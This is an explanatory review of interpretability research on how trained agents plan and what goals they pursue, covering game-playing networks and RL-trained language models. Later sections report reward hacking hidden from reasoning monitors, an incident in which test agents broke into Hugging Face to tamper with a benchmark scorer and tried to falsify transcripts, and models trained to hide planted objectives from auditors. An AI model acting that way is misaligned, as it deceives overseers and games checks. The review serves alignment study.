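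Evidence from training makes the second explanation less likely. Across checkpoints from the first 50 million training steps, the better the probes could read a checkpoint's plans, the more additional levels it tended to solve when given extra time to compute.

In the last test, the researchers tried to change the agent's plan. They designed levels with a short route and a long route, either for the agent or for a box. Normally the agent takes the short one. To make it take the long one, they added directions that the probes had learned to the network's activations. They added the direction for "never" at squares on the short route and the direction for the desired move at the start of the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size. The table shows how often the agent completed the level by the long route.

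| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors worked much better than the random ones in most cases, most clearly in the third layer. The random vectors still succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely, so some of the effect in the first two layers may come from disturbing the network near the short route. The result for boxes in the first layer is the weakest evidence.

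In the published examples, a few steps after the change, the probes decoded a new plan that followed the long route, though the researchers had edited only that route's first square. The researchers also kept adding the "never" vectors at every step, which could act like a wall across the short route. That would still be consistent with planning, because a planner would respond to a wall by finding another way.

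The probes also decoded plans in levels unlike those in training, including levels with extra boxes and targets and levels where walls appeared or disappeared during the episode. Such flexibility makes a planner hard to predict from its past routes. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and in another type of network, but they leave open whether model-free agents in general learn to plan.

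### How the network builds a path

Probes can show that a network has a plan without showing how the network makes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used the weights of another agent with the same design to work out much of how it plans. They didn't need probes to read the plan, because many of the network's 96 channels (32 in each layer) are already maps of future moves. In a "push right" channel, for example, a high activation on a square means that a box there will go right.

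The network builds its paths with kernels, the small grids of weights in its convolutional layers. Some kernels activate a few squares beside boxes and targets. Others extend each path about one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

A simplified example shows why working from both ends is fast. Suppose that six squares lie in a row, with a box on the first and a target just beyond the sixth. These are the activations of the "push right" channel:

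| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 | Square 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| after one extension | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| after two extensions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two halves meet after two extensions. A path that started only at the box would need five.

Separate kernels let a path turn corners by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's, so a "push right" path can continue as a "push down" path. These kernels have smaller weights than the ones that extend a path in a straight line, so the network tends to turn only when it can't go straight.

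Obstacles put negative values into the channels. The kernels that extend a path also carry these values back along it, which erases the path's last few squares and allows an alternative to grow. If two paths would send a box in different directions from the same square, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger path remains. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level with two equally good paths. When they removed the connections between the two channels, both paths stayed active.

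### How much of the network this explains

To test whether the agent relies on these maps, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information that selected channels carried over from earlier ticks, while letting the network recompute whatever it could from the current picture. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also tried 37 path channels chosen at random, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

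The path channels clearly matter most, but the explanation is incomplete. The researchers could not find a pattern in 21 of the 96 channels. These 21 are among the 37 channels whose removal did modest but real damage, so some may help the agent in ways nobody has described.

Reading channels directly also gave better control than using probes. The researchers tried to change the agent's next action in 10,000 situations. Editing the channels for box movement worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a probe of box movement. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers think the probes did worse because they also relied on channels that correlate with the plan but have no causal effect.

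The main analysis covers a single trained network, but Taufeeque and colleagues also found path channels, extension kernels and competition between paths in all four of the other independently trained networks they examined. Knowing how the agent plans also let them improve it. It had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, and long paths tended to fade on bigger ones. When they multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, the agent solved a 40 by 40 level.

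During training, the agent lost 0.1 in reward for every step, so its training objective included finishing quickly. However, the researchers found no sign that the path channels measure a path's length. The agent usually takes the shorter path because that path connects the box to the target first, and a connected path tends to suppress the alternatives. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent choose the longer of two paths. The agent therefore has a behavioural goal of taking short routes, but no part of the plan seems to represent shortness as a goal.

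Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. The evidence that it searches is strong. Its objective seems to be spread across the kernels that start paths at targets and those that assign negative values to obstacles, rather than stored in one place like the 9 for a queen in Shannon's formula. Changing the objective would therefore probably mean changing many weights.

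AI systems can now carry out some of this research. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents the trained Sokoban network and the question Bush and colleagues had asked. The agents had no internet access. On average, the team rediscovered 75.8% of 11 findings listed beforehand. It was best at finding suitable probes and less good at explaining and changing the network's plans. It also did not discover that the network searches from both ends.

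The team's language models may have seen the original paper in training, so the replication is not fully independent. But memory alone can't explain the result, because other systems built on the same models recovered only 6% to 19% of the findings.

### Looking ahead in chess

Researchers can use chess to test whether learned planning also appears in a network built to win games rather than to be studied. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, normally combines a neural network with a search. The network learned to match the results of searches, so planning shaped its training data, but researchers can switch off the search and let the network choose a move in one pass.

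In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a version of the network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, a transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. They gave it chess puzzles, which are positions with one clearly winning move. To exclude easy patterns, they kept only the roughly 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

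In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though nothing moves to h4 yet.

To check, the researchers changed each puzzle slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that changed the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's output. They then patched activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where White's second move would land lowered the odds of the correct move by an average factor of about 6.6, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the unrelated squares would reduce 50% to about 37%.

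Next, the researchers looked for the connection between the future move and the present one. Transformers use components called attention heads to copy information between positions, and each head has a table of numbers that sets how much each square receives from every other. One head often copied information from the landing square of White's second move to the landing square of the first. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting the number that controls this transfer to zero cut the odds of the correct move by at least as much as a drop in probability from 50% to 18%. This generally had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 numbers together.

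A probe predicted White's second move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a network with random weights.

These tests show that information about a good future move influences the present one, but not that the network compares several lines of play, as a search does. The researchers also selected hard puzzles that the network solved, many involving sacrifices, and the effects were weaker when Black's reply landed on a different square from White's first move.

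### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to White's third and fourth moves. Some of the same attention heads seemed to handle these later moves, but the signal was weaker for moves further ahead. Probes for the landing square of the fourth move had low accuracy, though higher than on a random network.

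Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, where the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the landing square of the second move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. This suggests that the network compared the later consequences of both lines.

The mechanism varied with the type of position. The head that Jenner and colleagues had found was most important when Black captured the piece that White had just moved, and it mattered more if checkmate followed. Another head was more active in puzzles without checkmate. Cruz acknowledges that the results could reflect sophisticated pattern matching rather than true planning. A network might, for example, have learned separate tricks for different kinds of sacrifice.

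*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that a newer Leela network works on several moves in parallel. The researchers replaced the network's layers with approximations made of sparse features and identified the 100 features that most influenced each candidate move. For the network's top two moves, only about 7% of the features on either list were on both. The overlap fell below 2% when the network strongly preferred one move.

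Separate computations for each move still compete to determine the final choice, and the network may not choose the best move. In one position examined by Lin and colleagues, which was not an isolated case, White could checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and another move 35.8%. When the researchers suppressed a feature that detected one of White's own pawns, far from the attack, the probability of the checkmate rose to 90.6%. They think the network had put too much weight on defence.

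### Winning moves that the network discards

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the top-ranked move after every layer of the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They found thousands of positions where the winning move ranked first at an earlier layer but the network played a different move.

Their method, called the logit lens, depends on how a transformer works. Each layer adds its results to a running total for each square, and the last part of the network converts the totals into move scores. To find out what the network would play after ten layers, the researchers set the contributions of the last five to zero and let the last part work as usual. (Leela also rescales the totals after each addition, and they kept those steps.)

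The moves favoured in the early layers were weak but recognisable as chess. In one puzzle, the network first favoured captures, then checks, and finally the correct knight sacrifice. Most of its skill appeared in the last few layers. In a tournament between the different stages, its Elo rating was 1,117 after 12 layers, 1,670 after 14 and 2,268 after all 15.

In many puzzles, however, the correct move ranked first at an earlier layer, but later layers ranked another move above it. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". After filtering for difficulty much as Jenner and colleagues had, they found 8,648 of them and 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They also required the network to find the rest of the winning line once it was given the first move.

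About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the puzzles ended in checkmate. In 97% of cases, the network's own value output gave the player to move a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose.

To test whether the correct move had ranked first by luck, without any look-ahead, the researchers repeated the three experiments on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results. The future landing square was unusually important, the same attention head carried information back from it, and a probe could predict the next move in the line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The interventions had somewhat smaller effects, partly because the correct move started with a lower probability.

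In 63% of forgotten puzzles, the readouts still ranked the correct move first after the last round of attention, so the last block of the network lowered its rank.

### Steering against caution

Because the discarded moves were mostly sacrifices and attacks, Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they used terms such as king safety from the handcrafted evaluation in a 2016 version of Stockfish. They calculated how much each legal move would change a term and averaged the changes, weighting each change by the probability the network gave that move.

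Suppose a layer gives a probability of 0.75 to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 0.25 to one that reduces it by 40. Its preference for king safety is 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 40 = 5. In Leela, early and middle layers favored attacking moves, while late layers increasingly favored moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

The researchers then changed the network's activations just before the last layer so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 519 that the original had failed but missed 129 that the original had solved. Random changes of the same size helped much less.

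Steering also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it did more than release answers that the last layer had suppressed. Puzzles reward bold moves, so making the network bolder everywhere will also improve its results on them. The experiment is good evidence that caution helps suppress the correct move. It does not explain how the network implements that caution, and the researchers tested only one network in detail.

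They also checked whether the training objective favored the cautious move. On the forgotten puzzles, the search that produces Leela's training targets put an average of 93.1% of its tries on the correct move. The network would therefore have learned to play these moves if the positions had come up often enough in training. Caution is usually sensible in chess, and the network seems to have generalized it to positions where it is wrong.

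### Whether the caution is a mistake

The last layer does some harm, but reading the network one layer earlier lowers its rating by about 600 Elo points. On puzzles that the network already solves, the last layer also helps the full engine find the answer with less searching.

In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained a newer Leela network further through self-play without search, penalizing it for dropping moves that the original network had rated as promising. In 71% of the puzzles the original network failed, it had ranked the correct move second. After about 2,000 updates, puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly. The newly solved puzzles were mostly near misses, and training recovered none of the solutions to which the original network had given less than about 5% probability.

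They also trained a copy on puzzles alone. It solved 96.8% of them, more than any other version, but its rating fell by 258 points. In 1,000 games against the original, it won 169 and lost 730, so a network that gets better at sacrifices does not necessarily get better at chess. Some of that loss may have nothing to do with caution, since training on such a narrow set of positions can damage other skills.

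### Predicting an action from an algorithm

An observer who used Leela's look-ahead to predict its next move would have been wrong on every forgotten puzzle. Watching only the moves would lead to different errors. An observer might conclude that the network couldn't find the checkmate, although most of its layers favored it, or might infer through inverse reinforcement learning that the network values a safe king more than a win, although its value output rates the winning move higher.

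The Sokoban studies provide better evidence that the plan controls the agent's actions, because the researchers changed the plan and the agent usually followed the new one. But the best edits to a box's route failed about one time in five, and the levels gave the agent little reason to depart from its plan. To test whether a plan determines an agent's actions, researchers need situations where the plan and the agent's habits favor different actions. Chess players had already collected thousands of these situations as puzzles that require a sacrifice. For most other agents, researchers would first have to identify the habits.

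## Language models trained with reinforcement learning

The maze, Sokoban and chess networks started training with random weights, so any goals they have came from training on one game each. A language model starts reinforcement learning after it has learned to predict a large amount of human writing. It can already continue texts written for different purposes, such as a love letter, a sales pitch or a ransom note. To identify the model's own goal, researchers have to distinguish it from the purposes the model can imitate.

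### Text as state, token as action

*From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a policy in the usual way. The state is the question plus every token the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The last layer scores each token in the vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as it did for the mouse's three moves.

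Suppose the question is "What is 12 + 9?" and the model has written "12 + 9 =". The program samples the next token, perhaps "21", adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Until the model uses a tool, the next state is always the old text plus the new token, so the choice of token fully determines it. To use a tool, the model writes a command, such as a web search, in an agreed format. Another program runs the command and adds the result to the text. Researchers sometimes treat the whole command as one action.

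A language model's prompt can set its goal. The same weights can steer a mouse towards the cheese or away from it, depending on what the user asks for. A language model will therefore work towards about as many outcomes as people request. Identifying the aims that persist regardless of the prompt, or override it, is more informative than listing those outcomes.

A representation of a goal is also weaker evidence that a language model pursues that goal than it was for the maze agent. The channels that tracked the cheese were good candidates for representing the maze agent's goal because the agent had little other use for the cheese's location. A language model needs to represent blackmail to understand a crime novel, so finding such a representation doesn't show that the model intends to blackmail anyone.

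Researchers can compare the model with the version before reinforcement learning. This shows what training changed, but it misses any goals the earlier version already had. Recovering a reward from the two models' answers has the same weakness.

### How many weights change

Reinforcement learning changes only about 5% to 30% of a language model's weights and leaves the rest unchanged within a small numerical tolerance, according to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (Balashov, 2025). Training a model to copy example answers changes far more of them. Balashov argues that small corrections are enough in reinforcement learning because the model trains on text close to what it would write anyway.

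The changed weights are spread through all the layers. In one model with 7 billion weights, about 20% changed, which leaves 1.4 billion to examine. Changing a small share of the weights can also change a model's purpose a lot, just as reversing one sign in Shannon's chess formula would make the program try to lose its queen. Researchers look at the activations to find out what the changed weights do.

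### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single activation in a language model rarely has a simple description, just as units A and B in the mixed mouse network had none. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns a list of activations x into a longer list of features z and keeps only the k largest. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations from those few features:

z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

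x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to bring x̂ as close to x as possible. Each feature has its own column in W_dec, called the feature's direction, which lists how much the feature adds to each activation. The full set of directions is called the dictionary.

In the mixed mouse network, A was u + r and B was u + 2r, where u is the number of rows up to the cheese and r the number of columns to the right. A good dictionary would contain the directions (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the encoder would compute 2A − B and B − A. At the start square the activations are 4 and 6, so both features equal 2, and the decoder rebuilds

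2 × (1, 1) + 2 × (1, 2) = (4, 6)

We can read the features as "two rows up" and "two columns right". The limit on active features favours directions like these. When the cheese is straight above the mouse, the first feature alone can reconstruct both activations, whereas a dictionary with other directions might need two features.

To label a feature, researchers look at the passages where it is most active.

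### One dictionary for a whole training run

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) compare a language model's features across training with a method called Fixed-SAE Track. They pool activations from the original model and all the later checkpoints, train one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the mixture and then freeze it. Separate autoencoders for each checkpoint would number their features in arbitrary orders, so feature 7 at the start of training would have nothing to do with feature 7 at the end. A feature's drift is its average activation at the end of training minus its average at the start.

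They applied this to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model with 28 layers, which they trained on mathematics problems for 600 steps with GRPO. Their main dictionary covered layer 27 and had 12,288 features, of which 32 could be active at once.

Only about ten features changed much, and they changed gradually. The largest drift was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27. This is compatible with Balashov's finding that the changed weights lie in every layer, because small changes can add up from layer to layer. However, the two studies used different models.

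Most of the features that grew responded to layout, such as arithmetic symbols, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of new steps. The features that shrank responded more to the content of the problem, such as its objects and units, and to connecting phrases.

The reward explains why layout mattered. The model earned 1 if its answer was correct and appeared inside a required wrapper, and 0 otherwise. Du and colleagues therefore measured strict accuracy, which requires both, and lenient accuracy, which ignores the format. They also tried to get the effect of training without any training, by adding the directions of the strengthened features to the original model's activations while it ran:

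| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers in the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| original, with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| after reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering reproduced the whole gain in strict accuracy, but steering in random directions did not. The steered model's lead is not meaningful, because it amounts to two problems on a test that, judging by the percentages and error margins, had 120. The researchers also chose the best of four steering strengths, and at twice that strength the model got almost nothing right.

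Strict accuracy more than tripled in training, but lenient accuracy rose by only about 3 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Most of the gain in strict accuracy therefore came from putting answers in the wrapper the grader required, rather than from better mathematics. On a problem about DVDs, the original model correctly worked out the answer, 7, but got no credit because it left out the wrapper. The trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and added the wrapper.

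In another, heavily trained run, the model's responses to its training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high. It had learned to write only the wrapped answer. It still wrote out its working at normal length on new problems, so testing it only on those would not have revealed the change.

### What longer training added

Longer reinforcement learning did improve the model's reasoning. The early gains had levelled off because the training program was shrinking the learning rate. Du and colleagues restarted from that point and trained for 2,000 more steps at a constant rate. Lenient accuracy reached 40.8%, up from the original model's 30.0%, and 98.3% of answers used the wrapper. The layout features had grown mostly early in training, and about 86% of the total growth in features was complete within 50 steps.

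Researchers also found a small set of features that the trained model needs for arithmetic. Removing these features cut its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than one percentage point. Yet increasing the activity of the arithmetic features in the original model recovered only about 6 of the 34 percentage points that training had added. These features stay active throughout an answer in the trained model but fade in the original. Training seems to have changed how the network sustains a computation, and adding a constant to its activations can't reproduce that change.

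Li and colleagues have a method for finding features that matter over a whole answer. They use the policy gradient, but they calculate how the probability of each token changes with the activations instead of with the weights. At each token, a feature's score increases by roughly

activation × (change in log π(a|s) per unit of activation) × advantage

For example, suppose a feature has an activation of 2 and each unit raises the log-probability of the chosen token by 0.1. In a correct answer with an advantage of 1.73, that token adds 0.35 to the feature's score. In a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58, it subtracts 0.12. The full method uses integrated gradients, so it averages the effect per unit (0.1 here) over a range of activations. When Li and colleagues amplified the features with the highest scores, the models reasoned better. These features help the model get answers right, but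 they would be useful whatever goal the answers served.

The experiments by Du and colleagues cover a narrow range. Changing activations gave clear results only in models with about 1.5 billion parameters. In models with 3 and 7 billion, the features that grew most also concerned layout, but removing features gave inconclusive results. The main dictionary failed to account for about half of the variation in the activations, and the researchers measured drift only at the last token of the prompt. They would have missed any change that the dictionary doesn't represent. Short training runs on mathematics are also weak evidence of what a large model might come to pursue after long training on many kinds of task.

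### New abilities or old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or brings out ones it already has. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that it mainly makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, and Shao and colleagues found that even spurious rewards can raise accuracy. But Wen and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning encourages correct reasoning, and Liu and colleagues reported that prolonged training lets a model solve problems it could not solve before.

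Du and colleagues tested this with 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. They let the untrained model try each problem 64 times, and it solved every one at least once. Repeated tries can reveal quite rare successes. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try, its chance of at least one success in 64 tries is

1 − 0.95⁶⁴ = 96%

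The result supports the view that training brings out existing abilities, at least for easy problems. However, this kind of test checks only the final number, so lucky guesses count as correct.

Both sides could be right about different lengths of training. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes produces. Suppose a solution needs two unusual steps, each with a probability of one in a thousand, so the model finds the whole solution once in a million tries. If the first step also helps on easier problems, training on those problems might raise its probability to one half. The model would then find the solution once in 2,000 tries, often enough for training to strengthen it.

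This dispute affects where researchers should look for a goal. After short training, a model's aims probably resemble something in the text it learned from, and researchers could look for them in the original model. Long training could produce aims that the original model never showed. Other stages of training also matter. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini models depends largely on supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy example answers.

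### A language model in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues applied the methods of the maze studies to a language model, gpt-oss-20b. They gave it grids written as text, with one token per square, and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. They tested ten grids for each of 30 combinations of grid size and wall density, and compared the model's moves with the best possible ones.

The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. It made no mistakes on grids without walls, but only 66.6% of its moves were optimal in full mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model, unlike the maze agent, wasn't drawn to one corner.

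The model did seem to be drawn to keys, and it sometimes picked up a useless one. The researchers tested this further with grids that had two equally short routes, one of which contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% with the key removed, a difference of only a few runs.

The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained also collected keys they didn't need, because every key had been useful during training. Arghal and colleagues didn't train gpt-oss-20b on these grids for their experiment, but they suspect it had learned from text about games that keys usually mean progress.

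The researchers then trained probes to recover a map of the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. On 11 by 11 grids, a non-linear probe identified 75.7% of the squares correctly, while a linear probe identified only 39.1%. The maps were blurred and often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, but the best guess at the goal's position was on average less than two steps off.

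Another probe tried to read the model's next ten moves. Written reasoning made the next move easier to read and the longer plan harder:

| What the probe had to get right | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| squares of the map | about 75% | about 60% |
| the next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |

The probe predicted the next five moves together more accurately from the activations before reasoning, but it was right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time, although a probe could beat that just by learning that consecutive moves are often in the same direction. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from representing the grid broadly toward representing the next move. The model may not need to keep the map in its latest activations, because a transformer can attend to the earlier tokens that describe the grid.

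Being able to predict a model's future moves from its activations doesn't prove that the model plans. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out that if a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe of its activations could predict what comes next, although counting in twos requires no planning. They count a model as planning only if a representation of a future word causes the model both to write that word and to prepare for it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" first if it is planning to write "accountant".

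In the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote "an". Switching such features off made the model less likely to write "an" where it was correct. Versions with 1.7 billion parameters or fewer always wrote "a". The larger versions often rhymed couplets but showed little sign of choosing the earlier words in a line to suit its rhyme.

Arghal and colleagues also tried a causal test, in which they patched in activations from grids where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they patched every layer at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the move. Patching every layer at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid. Patching a single layer at the kind of token where the probes had found the map had no effect. So although the map encodes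 a target, nobody has shown that altering it changes where the model heads, which a goal representation also requires.

The study also did not include a version of the model from before reinforcement learning, so it can't show which stage of training produced the map or the attraction to keys.

### Written reasoning as evidence of a goal

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, usually in plain English. A model may write, for example, that it will edit the tests because fixing the bug is too hard. Such statements are only indirect evidence of what the model is trying to do, because each word is an action that training makes more or less likely depending on the reward that follows. They are better evidence when nothing in training rewards the model for sounding well-intentioned.

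Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that also put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

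A monitor that caught every hack mentioned in the reasoning would have missed one in nine hacks at the start of this run and more than one in three at the end. An observer who only counted the mentions would have concluded that the model was becoming less likely to hack. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in mentions.

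Written reasoning can become misleading even if nobody penalises it for mentioning hacks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments that penalised models for moving too far from the original model's probabilities. The models learned to hack while their reasoning described solving the problem properly. One possible cause is that the penalty preserved the honest-sounding reasoning the original model would have written, while the reward for hacking was large enough to change the much shorter answer.

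### Attributing a motive to OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported that the agents did this to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done.

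Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they conclude that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack seemed to be to learn enough about the benchmark's scorer to trick it or tamper with it. Other agents wanted solutions to their own tasks, or access to shared resources.

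The agents' situation supports this conclusion. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, but within hours they had worked out how to produce the answer to any task, so they had little need to steal answers. Because they believed the scorer would check how they got an answer, they thought they needed a way to make it accept one they got by cheating.

That belief was apparently false. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not implemented such a check, and the agents could have passed with the answers they already had. An observer who assumed that the agents understood the scorer would struggle to explain why they continued. Their written reasoning showed the false belief, which made it possible to infer their goal.

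Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. This seems hard to reconcile with an agent that wants only the best score for itself. But some of those agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some false tool output. In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) describes these as easily noticed tests and adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The evidence is also limited because the data did not include all of the activity and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

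They also did not examine how the agents' training produced this behaviour. Learning about the scorer was a means to a passing score, and the agents may have pursued that score for its own sake or because they took it to be the task. The Decoder reports that METR has called on AI companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how they arose.

### Changing what a model believes

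Researchers can test a proposed motive by changing what a model believes, as in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues. *Why do models task game?* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's tendency to game a task depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability, and whether partial success would earn points, which would not be true of a fixed habit.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a test in which a hint showed a model which output would affect a reward-like number. As training went on, the model followed the hint more often when the number was called something like "score" or "grade". It did not follow the hint when the number was called a "cost" or a "loss", so it was not simply following every hint.

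A motive that passes such a test may still be limited to certain situations. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes a model trained in environments designed to encourage many different hacks. The model learned a wide range of them, could sometimes find new ones, and had what the paper calls "some light drive" to use them instead of making an honest attempt. But this drive hardly extended beyond tasks where the model could get the reward fairly easily.

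## Tests in which auditors search for a planted objective

Researchers who attribute a motive to a language model usually have no right answer to check it against. They can create one by training a known objective into a model and asking auditors who don't know the objective to find it. They call this test an auditing game and the trained model a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in laboratories. The auditors' score depends on what they may use, how many guesses they get and whether they know there is something to find.

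### A model that pleases a flawed grader

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game with a model whose planted objective was to score highly with its reward model, including by exploiting fictional flaws in it. For example, the reward model supposedly gave higher scores to answers that stated a country's population in brackets, even when it was irrelevant. The model learned about such flaws from invented documents and was trained to exploit them. Further training taught it not to admit this when asked.

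Auditors can't guess fictional flaws from what they know about real reward models, so anyone who names one must have learned of it from the model or its training data.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective. One of the techniques, according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), was to look at the active features in a sparse autoencoder. With only four teams, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The same auditors also can't repeat the test once they know the answer.

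AI agents can play as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent won the same game in 13% of runs. Single agents tended to stick to their first idea, so the researchers ran many in parallel and had another program combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so it might do worse on a new one.

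Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to finding the planted objective. But a data search can turn up documents that describe the objective. It would help less with a model that learned its goal from rewards, because the data might contain no such description.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. One version flatters every user, one subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and one gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Some of the behaviours are closer to habits than to objectives.

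The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models to copy 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This produced four models for each of the 14 behaviours, or 56 in total.

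Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before training against confession, models trained on documents admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on demonstrations did so on about 9%. The stronger method of training against confession reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively.

The auditor, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and had one additional tool in most set-ups. It played 16 times against each model, making up to ten guesses each time, and won if any guess was correct. The table shows some of the results.

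| Additional tool | Games won |
|---|---|
| none | 35.5% |
| text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| starting the model's answer for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| any of these three, without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| results from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion means giving the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts. The three tools were useful only when combined with it.

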